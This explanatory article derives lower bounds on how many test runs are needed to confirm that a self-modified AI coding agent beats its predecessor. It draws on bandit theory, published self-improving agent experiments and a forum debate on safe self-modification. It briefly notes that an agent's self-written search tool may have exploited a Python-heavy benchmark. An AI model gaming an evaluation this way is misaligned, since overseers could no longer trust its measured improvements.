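# Best-arm identification lower bounds and the cost of confirming that a modified AI system is better

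## Deciding whether a modified AI system is better than the current one

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding, by sampling, which of several random sources has the highest mean. Statisticians call each source an *arm*, after the lever of a slot machine. Much of the theory consists of proven lower bounds on the number of samples any procedure needs to pick the best arm reliably. Testing whether a modified AI system is better than the current one poses the same problem, because test scores are noisy and each test costs money. The problem recurs each time a self-modifying system changes itself.

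A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose one rewrites one of its own tools. It solved 50 of 100 programming tasks with the old tool, and it solves 53 of 100 with the new one. Should the agent keep the change?

If each attempt succeeds independently with a fixed probability p, the share of successes in n attempts has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the difference is

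$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times 0.50}{100}+\frac{0.53\times 0.47}{100}}\approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 percentage points, more than twice the improvement itself. A conventional 95% interval for the true improvement runs from about −11 to +17 points. Two identical agents that each succeed half the time would show a lead of three or more tasks for the second one in about 36% of such comparisons. Suppose the agent follows the obvious rule and keeps any change that scores higher. It will then keep a version that is truly 3 points better about 64% of the time, and a version that is truly 3 points *worse* about 31% of the time. That beats tossing a coin, though not by a lot.

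The example is invented, but a real case is the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which edits its own code. In each iteration, the researchers scored the newest version on a set of benchmarks, and the version with the best record so far then wrote the next one. They ranked versions by a weighted sum, with half the weight on benchmark score and a quarter each on dollar cost and running time. One benchmark was a fixed random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues. Fifteen iterations cost about $7,000.

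Accuracy on those 50 tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. That is about four standard errors if the runs were independent, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise. From the ninth iteration on, the scores were 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51%. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is around 10 points, so the small changes are almost no evidence of whether a given edit helped. Even the drop from 44% to 27% is less than two standard errors.

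### Proving an improvement and measuring one

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter rule for self-modification. A Gödel machine is a program whose initial code contains a proof searcher alongside the routine that does its ordinary work. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the code itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and an attempted proof. The machine switches to a replacement only when the searcher has proved that switching now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes searching further and perhaps finding something better later, so the proof has to cover those alternatives too. From this Schmidhuber derives that any switch the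 machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its resources.

The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without computing either, and sometimes that is easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the faster code. But the machine must skip every improvement that it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. To prove that a new file-editing tool improves a coding agent, it would need a formal account of how a large language model will behave with that tool, and nobody has one. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probability theory, so randomness does not rule out a proof. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining the formal model and the proof.

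So developers of self-improving systems since 2024 have mostly relied on measurement instead. Software engineering suits them because it supplies plenty of feedback that a computer can collect automatically, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls the common pattern "evaluate-and-select", which means running the modified agents on tasks and using the results to choose which to develop further. The agent of Robeyns and colleagues fits this pattern, as does the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), where a language model reads an agent's benchmark logs to choose the next change. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes MN runs.

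Improvements are often small. A table in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes some very large gains, but it also lists a rise from 70.6% to 72.0% on SWE-bench Verified for SWE-Pruner, a method that trims the text an agent reads. Even with one independent run of each version on all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the standard error of the difference would be almost 3 points, about twice the reported gain.

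Ren and colleagues themselves propose a system, ELITE, that aims to improve an agent without running any variants on benchmark tasks during the process. It writes several variants of the agent, reads the code of each, and merges the mechanisms that look compatible. On 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, their agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 88.3% for the best evaluate-and-select system they tested. Developers who use this method still have to test the final agent, as Ren and colleagues did, to find out whether it improved.

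### What the bounds are about

A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task, giving one score. The 50-against-53 comparison used 200 runs. Runs are a convenient unit of cost. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, the average cost per benchmark problem ranged from about $1.60 to $2.70, depending on the version.

An *arm* is one version of the system, treated only as a source of random scores. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) defines an arm as a probability distribution, and each choice of the arm produces an independent draw from it. The old and new coding agents can then each be treated as a coin with an unknown bias. The *current system* is the version in use, and the *candidate* is the proposed replacement.

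The *gap*, written Δ, is the true difference in mean score between two systems. If the current system would solve 50% of all the tasks that might come up and the candidate 53%, then Δ = 0.03. The 3 points measured in the example are only an estimate of the gap, and the candidate could easily be worse.

The *noise variance*, σ², is the variance of a single run's score. For a pass/fail task it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the system succeeds. It is 0.09 for a system that succeeds 90% of the time and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for one that succeeds half the time.

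The *error level*, δ, is the highest probability of a wrong decision that a procedure may have. A developer who makes 200 decisions with δ = 0.05 should expect at most 10 to be wrong, but cannot conclude that a particular accepted candidate has a 95% chance of being better, because that chance also depends on how good candidates usually are. The mistake that matters most for a self-improving system is *false acceptance*, which means adopting a candidate that is worse than the current system or only equally good. Schmidhuber allows a relaxed version of his machine that accepts any change it can prove harmless, and by that looser standard adopting an equally good candidate would not be a mistake.

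The last term needs more explanation. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average evidence, in log-likelihood, that one sample gives for its true distribution against another. Suppose a system's true success rate is 53%, and the rival hypothesis is 50%. A success is a little more probable under the true rate, and adds ln(0.53/0.50) ≈ 0.0583 to the evidence in its favour. A failure subtracts ln(0.50/0.47) ≈ 0.0619. On average, one run contributes

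$$0.53\times 0.0583-0.47\times 0.0619\approx 0.0018.$$

The data are 20 times as probable under the truth as under the rival when the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 1,660 runs on average. If the two rates were 90% and 50%, each run would add about 0.37 on average, and roughly eight runs would be enough. If the rival hypothesis is that the system never succeeds, a single success refutes it, and the divergence is infinite.

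For two normal distributions with means Δ apart and the same variance σ², the KL divergence is exactly Δ²/(2σ²). This is also a good approximation for pass/fail scores when the gap is small. Halving the gap therefore cuts the evidence from each run to a quarter.

### Two ways to pose the problem, and what a lower bound claims

Kaufmann and colleagues divide a procedure for choosing between arms into three rules, which determine which arm to sample next, when to stop, and which arm to recommend. The criteria for a good procedure depend on what the experimenter fixes in advance.

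Under *fixed confidence*, the experimenter sets the error level and samples until the procedure meets it. For example, a developer might accept a 5% risk of choosing the wrong version and do as many runs as that requires. The number of runs is random and depends on a gap the developer does not know. Under *fixed budget*, the experimenter sets the number of runs, and the error probability is whatever results. The coding agent comparison with 100 tasks per version had a fixed budget of 200 runs and an error probability of about a third.

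Under a fixed-confidence lower bound, any procedure that meets error level δ on every possible pair of arms needs, on average, at least a certain number of runs on a particular pair. This applies even to procedures nobody has invented yet and to adaptive ones, which use the results so far to decide which arm to run next. To see why such a bound exists, imagine one world in which the candidate is 3 points better than the current system and another in which it is 3 points worse. A reliable procedure must usually accept the candidate in the first world and usually reject it in the second. But it sees only the scores, and after a handful of runs their probability distribution is nearly the same in both worlds. The procedure's probability of accepting the candidate must then be nearly the same in both worlds too. These two probabilities can move apart only as fast as evidence accumulates, and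 the KL divergence measures that rate.

The bound applies only to procedures that are reliable "on every possible pair." A procedure that always recommends the candidate needs no runs and is right whenever the candidate is better, but it doesn't contradict the bound because it is always wrong on the other pairs.

The bound is on the average number of runs, so a procedure may sometimes stop earlier by chance. It also applies only to procedures that learn about the arms from their scores alone, so it does not cover someone who also reads the candidate's code and finds a bug.

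### From crop trials to A/B tests

Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace the problem to agriculture and medicine. Researchers in the 1940s knew how to test whether several grains gave the same average yield. If the test rejected that, they wanted to know which grain was best, a question that Paulson raised in 1949. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, showed how to calculate the number of observations needed from the experimenter's desired probability of a correct ranking and a specified difference between the means.

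Bechhofer's difference, which later writers call the indifference zone, is the smallest one worth detecting. A procedure with a fixed number of observations needs it because the probability of declaring the candidate better changes smoothly as the true gap passes through zero, so it cannot be below 5% when the candidate is very slightly worse and above 95% when it is very slightly better. The experimenter must either give up the guarantee for tiny gaps, as Bechhofer did, or let the number of observations grow without limit as the gap shrinks, as fixed-confidence procedures without an indifference zone do.

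Paulson (1964), in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*, kept the specified difference but let the experimenter drop inferior arms along the way. Elimination is still one of the basic strategies. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, recount that a 2002 elimination procedure came within a logarithmic factor of a lower bound that followed in 2004, and that work in 2013 reduced this factor to a doubly logarithmic one. For practical purposes, then, procedures can come close to the lower bounds, at least in how the number of samples scales with the gap.

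Machine learning researchers reached the problem from the study of *multi-armed bandits*, which goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson on medical trials. In the usual bandit problem the reward from every draw counts, as it does for a doctor who wants to cure patients while still learning which drug works. In best-arm identification, only the final choice matters. This fits the testing of AI systems, since a failed benchmark task uses up a run but does no other harm.

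With two arms, the problem is an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different groups of visitors and counts how many in each group buy something. Comparing the current AI system with a candidate is the same problem. With more arms, the test compares many models. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) treats the human evaluation of translation systems this way, with each model as an arm and each draw as a judgment of its output on one more test item.

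### The assumptions behind the basic bounds

The simplest bounds assume that each arm stays the same throughout the test. A self-modifying system can violate this assumption by changing during the test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes one such system, Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own software while it works through its tasks. The agent may therefore be different by the eightieth task than it was on the first, and its average score may combine results from different versions.

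The lower bounds also assume a fixed distribution of tasks, and the gap between the two systems is defined only relative to that distribution. Robeyns and colleagues found that their agent got better at locating where a name is defined in a codebase after it wrote itself a new search tool. They note that the tool may have exploited their benchmarks being mostly in Python. The improvement on those tasks can be real even if the gap is smaller, or zero, on a mixture of programming languages.

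Finally, the runs must be independent. The calculation for 50 against 53 relied on this when it added the two variances. Developers usually give both versions the same 100 tasks, and both tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones. This shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the true standard error may be well below 7 points. Repeating tasks can instead raise the true standard error above 7 points. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks also make 100 runs, but they provide much less information about how a system would do on a new task than single attempts at 100 different tasks.

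## The fewest runs that can establish a difference at a chosen confidence

Suppose again that the current system solves 50% of tasks and the candidate 53%. Any procedure that can pick the better of any two systems with at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 4,700 runs on average to pick the better of these two. The coding agent that tried each version on 100 tasks used 200 runs. The 4,700 comes from a theorem of Kaufmann and colleagues, and the proof is short enough to follow almost in full.

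### A world with the order reversed

The proof makes the earlier comparison of two worlds precise. The candidate is better in the true world and worse in the reversed world, where its scores, and perhaps the current system's, follow a different distribution. A reliable procedure must return different answers in the two worlds, so the scores must contain enough evidence to tell the worlds apart.

One can measure that evidence with a running total, L. After each run, divide the probability of the score in the true world by its probability in the reversed world, and add the logarithm of the ratio to L. On average, a run of the candidate adds the KL divergence between its true distribution ν₁ and its distribution ν₁′ in the reversed world. A run of the current system adds the divergence between ν₂ and ν₂′. If the procedure makes N₁ runs of the candidate and N₂ of the current system, then

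$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathbb{E}[N_1]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_1,\nu_1')+\mathbb{E}[N_2]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_2,\nu_2'),$$

where E is an average over the luck of the draw in the true world. This is an application of Wald's lemma. It holds even if the procedure chooses as it goes along which system to run next and when to stop, provided that those choices depend only on scores already in hand.

The next step connects L with the verdict. A sequence of scores that has brought the total to L is e^(−L) times as probable in the reversed world as in the true one. So the probability P′ of accepting the candidate in the reversed world equals the probability P of accepting it in the true world, multiplied by the average of e^(−L) over the sequences that lead to acceptance. By Jensen's inequality, the average of e^(−L) is at least e raised to minus the average of L. Therefore

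$$P'(\text{accept})\;\ge\;P(\text{accept})\,\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}[L\mid\text{accept}]\big).$$

Taking logarithms, the average evidence on the occasions when the procedure accepts is at least log(P(accept)/P′(accept)). The same argument works for rejection. Weighting the two results by how often each verdict occurs in the true world gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\;\ge\;P(\text{accept})\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P'(\text{accept})}+P(\text{reject})\log\frac{P(\text{reject})}{P'(\text{reject})}.$$

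The right-hand side is itself a KL divergence, between two coins. One lands on "accept" as often as the procedure accepts in the true world, and the other as often as it accepts in the reversed world. So a verdict can't contain more evidence about which world is real than the scores it is based on. Kaufmann and colleagues state this as a lemma for any number of arms, and their other fixed-confidence lower bounds follow from it too.

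Because the procedure accepts with probability at least 1 − δ in the true world and at most δ in the reversed one, the right-hand side is at least (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues use a simpler expression that is never larger, log(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 for δ = 0.05. This lowers the bound by a fifth at δ = 0.05 and by almost nothing at very small δ. The figures below use the simpler form, so at δ = 0.05 they understate the minimum number of runs.

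### Choosing the nearest reversed world

The inequality holds for every reversed world, so the strongest bound comes from the one that is hardest to distinguish from the true world. The obvious choice is to leave the current system at 50% and lower the candidate from 53% to just under 50%. Each run of the candidate then adds about 0.0018 to L, the divergence found earlier between 53% and 50%, and each run of the current system adds nothing. If the runs are divided equally between the two systems, L grows by an average of about 0.0009 per run.

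A better choice is to move both systems to 51.5%, with the candidate very slightly below the current system. Each system then moves by 1.5 points, instead of one moving by 3. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so each run adds only 0.00045, whichever system it comes from. A procedure therefore can't reduce the number of runs needed by running one system more often than the other. Dividing 2.12 by 0.00045 gives the 4,700 runs.

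In general, let c\* be the larger of the two divergences KL(ν₁, ν₁′) and KL(ν₂, ν₂′) in the reversed world where that larger one is smallest. The theorem is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{runs}]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{c_*}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

For normal scores with equal variance, the nearest reversed world puts both systems at the midpoint. Each moves by Δ/2, so each run adds (Δ/2)²/(2σ²) = Δ²/(8σ²), and

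$$\mathbb{E}[\text{runs}]\;\ge\;\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

This is the total for both systems. Moving only one system would have given 4σ²/Δ², a valid bound but half as strong as 8σ²/Δ². If the two systems have different noise, the factor 8σ² becomes 2(σ₁ + σ₂)², and the best procedure runs each system in proportion to its standard deviation. This rarely matters for pass/fail tasks, because two systems with similar success rates have nearly the same noise. Kaufmann and colleagues find that an unequal split gains little there.

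For pass/fail scores, the same formula is a good approximation when the gap is small, with σ² = μ(1 − μ) for a success rate of μ. It assumes fresh, independent runs of both systems. Giving both systems the same tasks, or already knowing the current system's success rate precisely, reduces the number of runs needed.

### Numbers of runs

The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.25, the variance for a system that succeeds half the time. The last column assumes $2 a run, within the range Robeyns and colleagues paid per problem when their coding agent rewrote itself.

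| True gap | Fewest runs on average, both systems together | Cost at $2 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 424 | $850 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | $3,400 |
| 3 points | 4,700 | $9,400 |
| 1 point | 42,400 | $85,000 |
| 0.1 point | 4.2 million | $8.5 million |

Comparing systems that nearly always succeed, or nearly always fail, takes fewer runs. At a success rate of 90%, the noise variance is 0.09, and establishing a one-point gap takes about 15,300 runs instead of 42,400.

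The text-trimming method SWE-Pruner reportedly raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 72.0%. If those were the true success rates, the bound would be about 17,700 runs. Running each version once on all 500 tasks in the benchmark gives 1,000 runs.

Developers who have taken a statistics course may know a different formula. To detect a difference Δ between two groups with a one-sided error of 5% and a power of 80%, the usual recipe calls for a total of

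$$\frac{4\sigma^2\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points that a standard normal variable stays below 95% and 80% of the time. For a one-point gap this comes to about 62,000. That looks odd at first. The recipe lets the test miss a real one-point gain 20% of the time, whereas the bound allows only 5%, and yet the recipe needs more runs.

The two figures differ partly because 62,000 runs are sufficient, while 42,400 is a lower bound. The recipe also fixes the number of runs in advance, while the bound applies to the average number used by procedures that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The recipe must accept a one-point gain at least 80% of the time and an equally good candidate at most 5% of the time. Putting these requirements into the change-of-measure argument gives a lower bound of about 38,000 runs, which is below 42,400, as expected for an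 easier task.

The recipe's guarantee does not cover gains smaller than one point. With 62,000 runs, the test would accept a true half-point gain only about 34% of the time. A fixed-confidence procedure must be right 95% of the time for a half-point gain too, so it needs more runs in that case, at least 170,000 on average.

### Confidence is cheap and small gaps are expensive

The bound grows only logarithmically as the error level δ shrinks. With a one-point gap, every tenfold reduction in δ adds 46,000 runs, whether from 5% to 0.5% or from one in a million to one in ten million. The bound is also proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so dividing the gap by ten multiplies the number of runs by 100.

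Even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, log(1/(2.4δ)) is only about 229, or 108 times its value at δ = 0.05. Confirming a one-point gap then takes about 4.6 million runs. Near-certainty about a one-point gap therefore takes roughly as many runs as 95% confidence about a gap of a tenth of a point.

The figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ comes from a LessWrong forum discussion about whether a self-modifying AI could rely on statistics at all. The discussion was under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post that introduced a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of successors very like itself, with the same goals. If each self-modification carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, a hundred of them would carry a 63% chance. The post therefore argues that statistical testing, such as measuring average performance on a set of test problems, is unsuitable for any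 change that could fail catastrophically, such as a change to the code that represents the system's goals. A mathematical proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, each proof in a long series adds no significant new risk.

One commenter objected that statistical methods can also produce guarantees with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The reply was that no test could do this for a generic optimization problem without something like 10¹⁰⁰ examples, because a smaller sample would probably not include a failure slightly more probable than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The commenter answered that it depends on the guarantee. Far fewer samples can show with that much confidence that two means differ by at most 0.01, as long as the samples are independent or not too dependent.

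The commenter was right about the arithmetic. Determining which system has the higher mean takes at least 4.6 million runs when the gap is one point. That many runs, divided equally between the systems, are also enough. By a standard tail bound, if the gap is a point or more, the chance that the worse system scores higher is at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At $2 a run, 4.6 million runs would cost $9.2 million, but the number of runs is about 93 orders of magnitude smaller than 10¹⁰⁰.

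The reply was right, however, about a different question, which is whether the candidate has rare but severe failures. A candidate that is one point better on average but wipes a user's disk once in a hundred million runs would easily pass a comparison of means, and 4.6 million runs would probably not reveal the problem.

The two also disagreed over whether the assumptions of such a test could be true, and the sceptic had the stronger case. The sceptic had already told the commenter that a guarantee from samples is only as reliable as the belief that they come from exactly the distribution the system will meet in use, and that here the match would have to hold to the hundredth decimal place. The sceptic later offered to accept a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per modification from any statistical method whose assumptions were true, but expected the truth of the assumptions to be the obstacle.

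Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a bug in the test software has swapped the two systems' labels. The swap would affect every run, so no number of runs can bring the probability of a wrong decision below about one in a million. With a one-point gap, the bound reaches that level at about 259,000 runs. The remaining 4.3 million runs would reduce the calculated error probability but not the real one. If runs are instead correlated only within small groups, such as repeated attempts at the same task, the developer needs more runs, but the error probability still falls exponentially.

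A self-modifying system may not need an error level anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Another comment in the discussion describes the aim as surviving a billion successive self-modifications. An error level of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision is enough to keep the total chance of a wrong comparison below 5% over a billion decisions. For a one-point gap, that requires about 457,000 runs per decision, eleven times as many as at δ = 0.05. A large developer could afford one such decision, if the independence assumption holds well enough to support that error level. At $2 a run, a billion of them would cost about 900 trillion dollars.

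### The cost of not knowing the gap

Suppose the developer knew that one system succeeds 50% of the time and the other 51%, and only had to find out which was which. The only alternative to rule out would then be the one with the two rates swapped. Each system's rate would differ by the full gap between these two possibilities, instead of half of it, so each run would supply four times as much evidence. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a classical procedure, is optimal for this problem, and Kaufmann and colleagues give the average number of runs it needs as about (2σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ), or 15,000 here. A developer testing a new modification doesn't know the two rates, so the procedure has to work for every pair of means, including, as Jamieson and Nowak stress, pairs that are arbitrarily close.

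The bound of 8σ²/Δ² already includes the fourfold increase. There is a further increase in the runs required, which grows without limit, though extremely slowly, as the gap shrinks.

It comes from the behavior of the running sum of differences between the two systems' scores. If the systems are equally good, this sum is a random walk with no drift. Its typical distance from zero after t steps is proportional to √t, but a walk that continues forever occasionally goes farther. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact size of these larger excursions. If each step has variance 1, the walk keeps returning close to a distance of √(2t log log t) from zero, both above and below, and it eventually stays within any fixed multiple of that distance greater than one.

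Now suppose there is a gap of Δ. The drift contributes tΔ to the sum. Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, ask when this drift outgrows the largest excursions that chance alone would produce. Setting tΔ equal to √(2t log log t) and solving for t gives

$$t\approx\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2}.$$

This is a heuristic, but a theorem that Farrell proved in 1964 supports it. Farrell considered normal observations with variance 1 and an unknown mean Δ, and a procedure that must decide whether Δ is positive or negative. Suppose its error probability is at most δ for every nonzero Δ, with δ below one half. There are then arbitrarily small gaps at which the procedure needs, on average, at least about

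$$(2-4\delta)\,\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\,\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2}$$

observations. Jamieson and colleagues carry this over to two arms by supposing that the mean of one arm is known, which can only make the problem easier. The theorem does not apply to each small gap separately. A developer may tune a procedure to be cheap at one particular gap, but no procedure can beat this rate at all small gaps.

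The proof depends on where a procedure's stopping thresholds lie. An optimal procedure continues while the sum lies between −B and B, where B may grow with t, and decides by which threshold the sum crosses. If the thresholds eventually lie inside the range of the chance excursions, a walk with no drift is certain to cross one of them and is equally likely to cross either. A drift of one part in a billion hardly changes these odds, so for such a gap the procedure is wrong nearly half the time. The thresholds must therefore lie outside that range. But then a walk with a small real drift has a fair chance of staying between them until the drift builds up, which takes on the order of Δ⁻² log log Δ⁻² steps.

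A doubly logarithmic factor separated the best bandit procedure of 2013 from the lower bound. The procedure's inventors conjectured that nobody could remove the factor, but it was unclear whether the procedure could be improved or the bound could be raised. Jamieson and colleagues pointed out that Farrell's theorem, published half a century earlier in the statistics literature, accounts for the factor.

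The factor is small. With σ = 0.5, and with the gap measured in standard deviations as the theorem requires, log log Δ⁻² is about 1.2 for a 10-point gap, 2.1 for a one-point gap and 2.5 for a gap of a tenth of a point. It roughly doubles while Δ⁻² grows ten-thousandfold. The best guarantees for actual procedures add it to log(1/δ), so it matters less as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is only 3, similar in size to the extra term, but at δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it is 230 and the extra term hardly matters.

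Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that developers should not ignore the log t term in the stopping threshold at everyday error levels. The simulations compared two normal distributions with means 0.01 apart and variance 0.25, repeating each experiment a million times. A threshold of log(1/δ) is appropriate for a single look at the data at a time fixed beforehand, but when the procedure checked it throughout the experiment, the error rate could exceed δ. With a threshold of log((log t + 1)/δ), the error rate stayed below δ.

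Proven guarantees require more runs. Kaufmann and colleagues also give an explicit threshold that provably respects the error level for normal scores. With a one-point gap and δ = 0.05, a procedure using it would typically stop after about 200,000 runs, nearly five times the lower bound. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it would stop after about 5 million, within 10% of the bound. The table therefore understates how many runs developers will need at the 5% level, but it is close when they need extreme confidence.

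### When the two systems are equally good

Many modifications make no difference. For example, an agent might rename a variable in its own code or reword a prompt without changing its effect. The gap Δ is then zero, an arbitrarily small change in the true means could make either version better, and 8σ²/Δ² is infinite.

If two systems are equally good, a procedure with a 5% error level has at least a 90% chance of never stopping. To see why, fix some number of runs, say a million. If the current system is better by a sufficiently tiny amount, the first million scores have practically the same distribution as they would for two equal systems. The procedure can accept the candidate at most 5% of the time when the current system is better, so the same limit applies when the systems are equal. The same argument, with the candidate slightly better instead, shows that the procedure can reject the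 candidate at most 5% of the time. So for two equal systems there is at least a 90% chance that the procedure has not stopped after a million runs, and this holds for any other number of runs. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no two systems tie for best, but that assumption fails when an agent makes a change that doesn't affect its performance, such as renaming a variable.

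The usual remedy is a tolerance, ε. The procedure must recommend, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system whose mean is within ε of the best one, so either answer is correct if the two systems differ by less than ε. This approach is closely related to Bechhofer's indifference zone. In 2004, Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound for the relaxed problem in which arms that are practically as good as the best contribute terms of order 1/ε² instead of 1/Δ². Kaufmann and colleagues give a tighter bound. Under it, comparing two equal systems with a success rate of 50% takes at least about 10,600 runs when ε is one percentage point and δ is 0.05.

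A simple procedure comes within a factor of three of that. It runs each system about 13,500 times, 27,000 runs in all, and keeps the one with the higher score. If the true gap is one point or more, this picks the worse system at most 5% of the time. If the gap is smaller, either choice counts as correct. The number of runs is the same whatever the true gap. It is well below the 42,400 runs that the table gives for a one-point gap because the simple procedure has no guarantee for gaps of less than a point. The larger bound comes from requiring one.

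The tolerance has a drawback for a self-improving system, because adopting a slightly worse candidate counts as a correct decision. Losing half a point once may be harmless, but twenty such losses in a row would lower the score by ten points without violating the procedure's guarantee.

The developer can avoid this by applying the tolerance to one side only. The procedure must then reject a candidate that is no better than the current system and accept one that is at least a point better, each with at most a 5% chance of error. Either verdict is allowed for gains in between. The cases it has to separate are now one point apart instead of two, so a fixed-size test needs four times as many runs, about 108,000. If the developer accepts a 20% chance of missing a one-point gain instead of 5%, the number falls to the 62,000 runs given by the textbook formula.

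## What a fixed number of runs can establish

In practice, the benchmark usually determines the number of runs. Once a developer has run both systems on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the test is over, however unclear the result. It then helps to know how often such a test picks the wrong system.

Suppose two systems each make 500 independent pass/fail runs and succeed about half the time. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.25/500), or 3.2 percentage points. The worse system then scores higher about 26% of the time if the true gap is 2 points, and about 38% of the time if it is 1 point. The table gives this probability for other test sizes, counting half of all ties as errors.

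| Runs of each system | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 2 points | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 39% | 24% |
| 500 | 38% | 26% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 26% | 10% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.2% | under one in a trillion |

The developer knows which row applies but not which column, so a 500-task test has no single error probability. The developer can still work out beforehand the smallest gap for which the test is reliable. With 500 runs of each system, the error probability is below 5% only for gaps of more than 5.2 points.

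A developer who picks the higher scorer will also falsely accept an equally good candidate half the time. Requiring the candidate to solve at least 27 more tasks than the current system lowers this to about 5%. But a candidate that is truly 2 points better then passes only about 15% of the time, and one that is 5 points better passes slightly less than half the time.

A cleverer procedure could not get more out of the same 1,000 runs for a gap of 2 points around 50%, even if the developer knew that one system succeeds 51% of the time and the other 49%, and only had to find out which was which. If the systems are A and B, a success by A or a failure by B can be counted as a vote for A, and any other result as a vote for B. Each vote goes to the better system with probability 51%, whichever system the developer chose to run. A thousand runs are therefore equivalent to a thousand tosses of a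 coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and the majority favors the worse system about 26% of the time. Another procedure can have a lower error rate when A is better only by having a higher one when B is better.

### The fastest rate at which the error can fall

Kaufmann and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for long tests. Let p_t be the probability that a procedure recommends the worse system after t total runs. A procedure is *consistent* if p_t goes to zero as t grows, for every pair of systems with different means. This requirement is weak, since running both systems equally often and picking the higher scorer satisfies it.

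With ν₁ and ν₂ as the true score distributions and ν₁′ and ν₂′ as those of a reversed world, in which the other system is better, define

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}=\min_{\text{reversed worlds}}\;\max\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_1',\nu_1),\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_2',\nu_2)\big\}.$$

Then no consistent procedure can make its error probability fall at a faster exponential rate than

$$p_t\approx\exp(-t/\kappa).$$

κ is the *complexity* of the comparison, the number of further runs needed to divide the error by e (about 2.7). (The paper's introduction gives the rate as exp(−κt), but its definition of κ implies exp(−t/κ).) For normal scores with equal variance, κ = 8σ²/Δ². With σ² = 0.25, κ is 20,000 runs for a one-point gap and 5,000 for a two-point gap.

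The theorem describes how fast the error probability falls in the long run, but a 500-task benchmark provides far too few runs for that rate to apply. For a two-point gap, 1,000 runs are a fifth of κ, so exp(−t/κ) is 82%, while the actual error probability is 26%. When t is small, it is better to calculate the error probability directly, as in the table. The exponential is more useful for judging how much additional runs would reduce an error probability that is already small.

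The KL divergences here are KL(ν′, ν), with the arguments in the opposite order from the fixed-confidence bound. That bound concerned the average number of runs in the true world, so it used KL(ν, ν′), the evidence that true scores give against a reversed world. With a fixed budget, the number of runs is known, and the unknown is the probability of a rare event in which the true systems produce scores that lead to the wrong verdict.

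To bound that probability, start in the reversed world. There a consistent procedure almost always returns the verdict that would be wrong in the true world, and it does so on seeing scores that are typical of the reversed world. The error probability in the true world is therefore at least about as large as the chance that the true systems produce such scores by luck. That chance shrinks with each run by a factor whose logarithm is, on average, the evidence that a score from the reversed world gives against the true one. This is KL(ν′, ν). The formal proof applies the same change-of-measure inequality as before, with the two worlds swapped:

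$$\mathbb{E}'[N_1]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_1',\nu_1)+\mathbb{E}'[N_2]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_2',\nu_2)\;\gtrsim\;\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

E′ denotes the average over random outcomes in the reversed world. Since N₁ and N₂ add up to t, the left-hand side is at most t times the larger divergence. Choosing the reversed world that minimizes this larger divergence gives the theorem.

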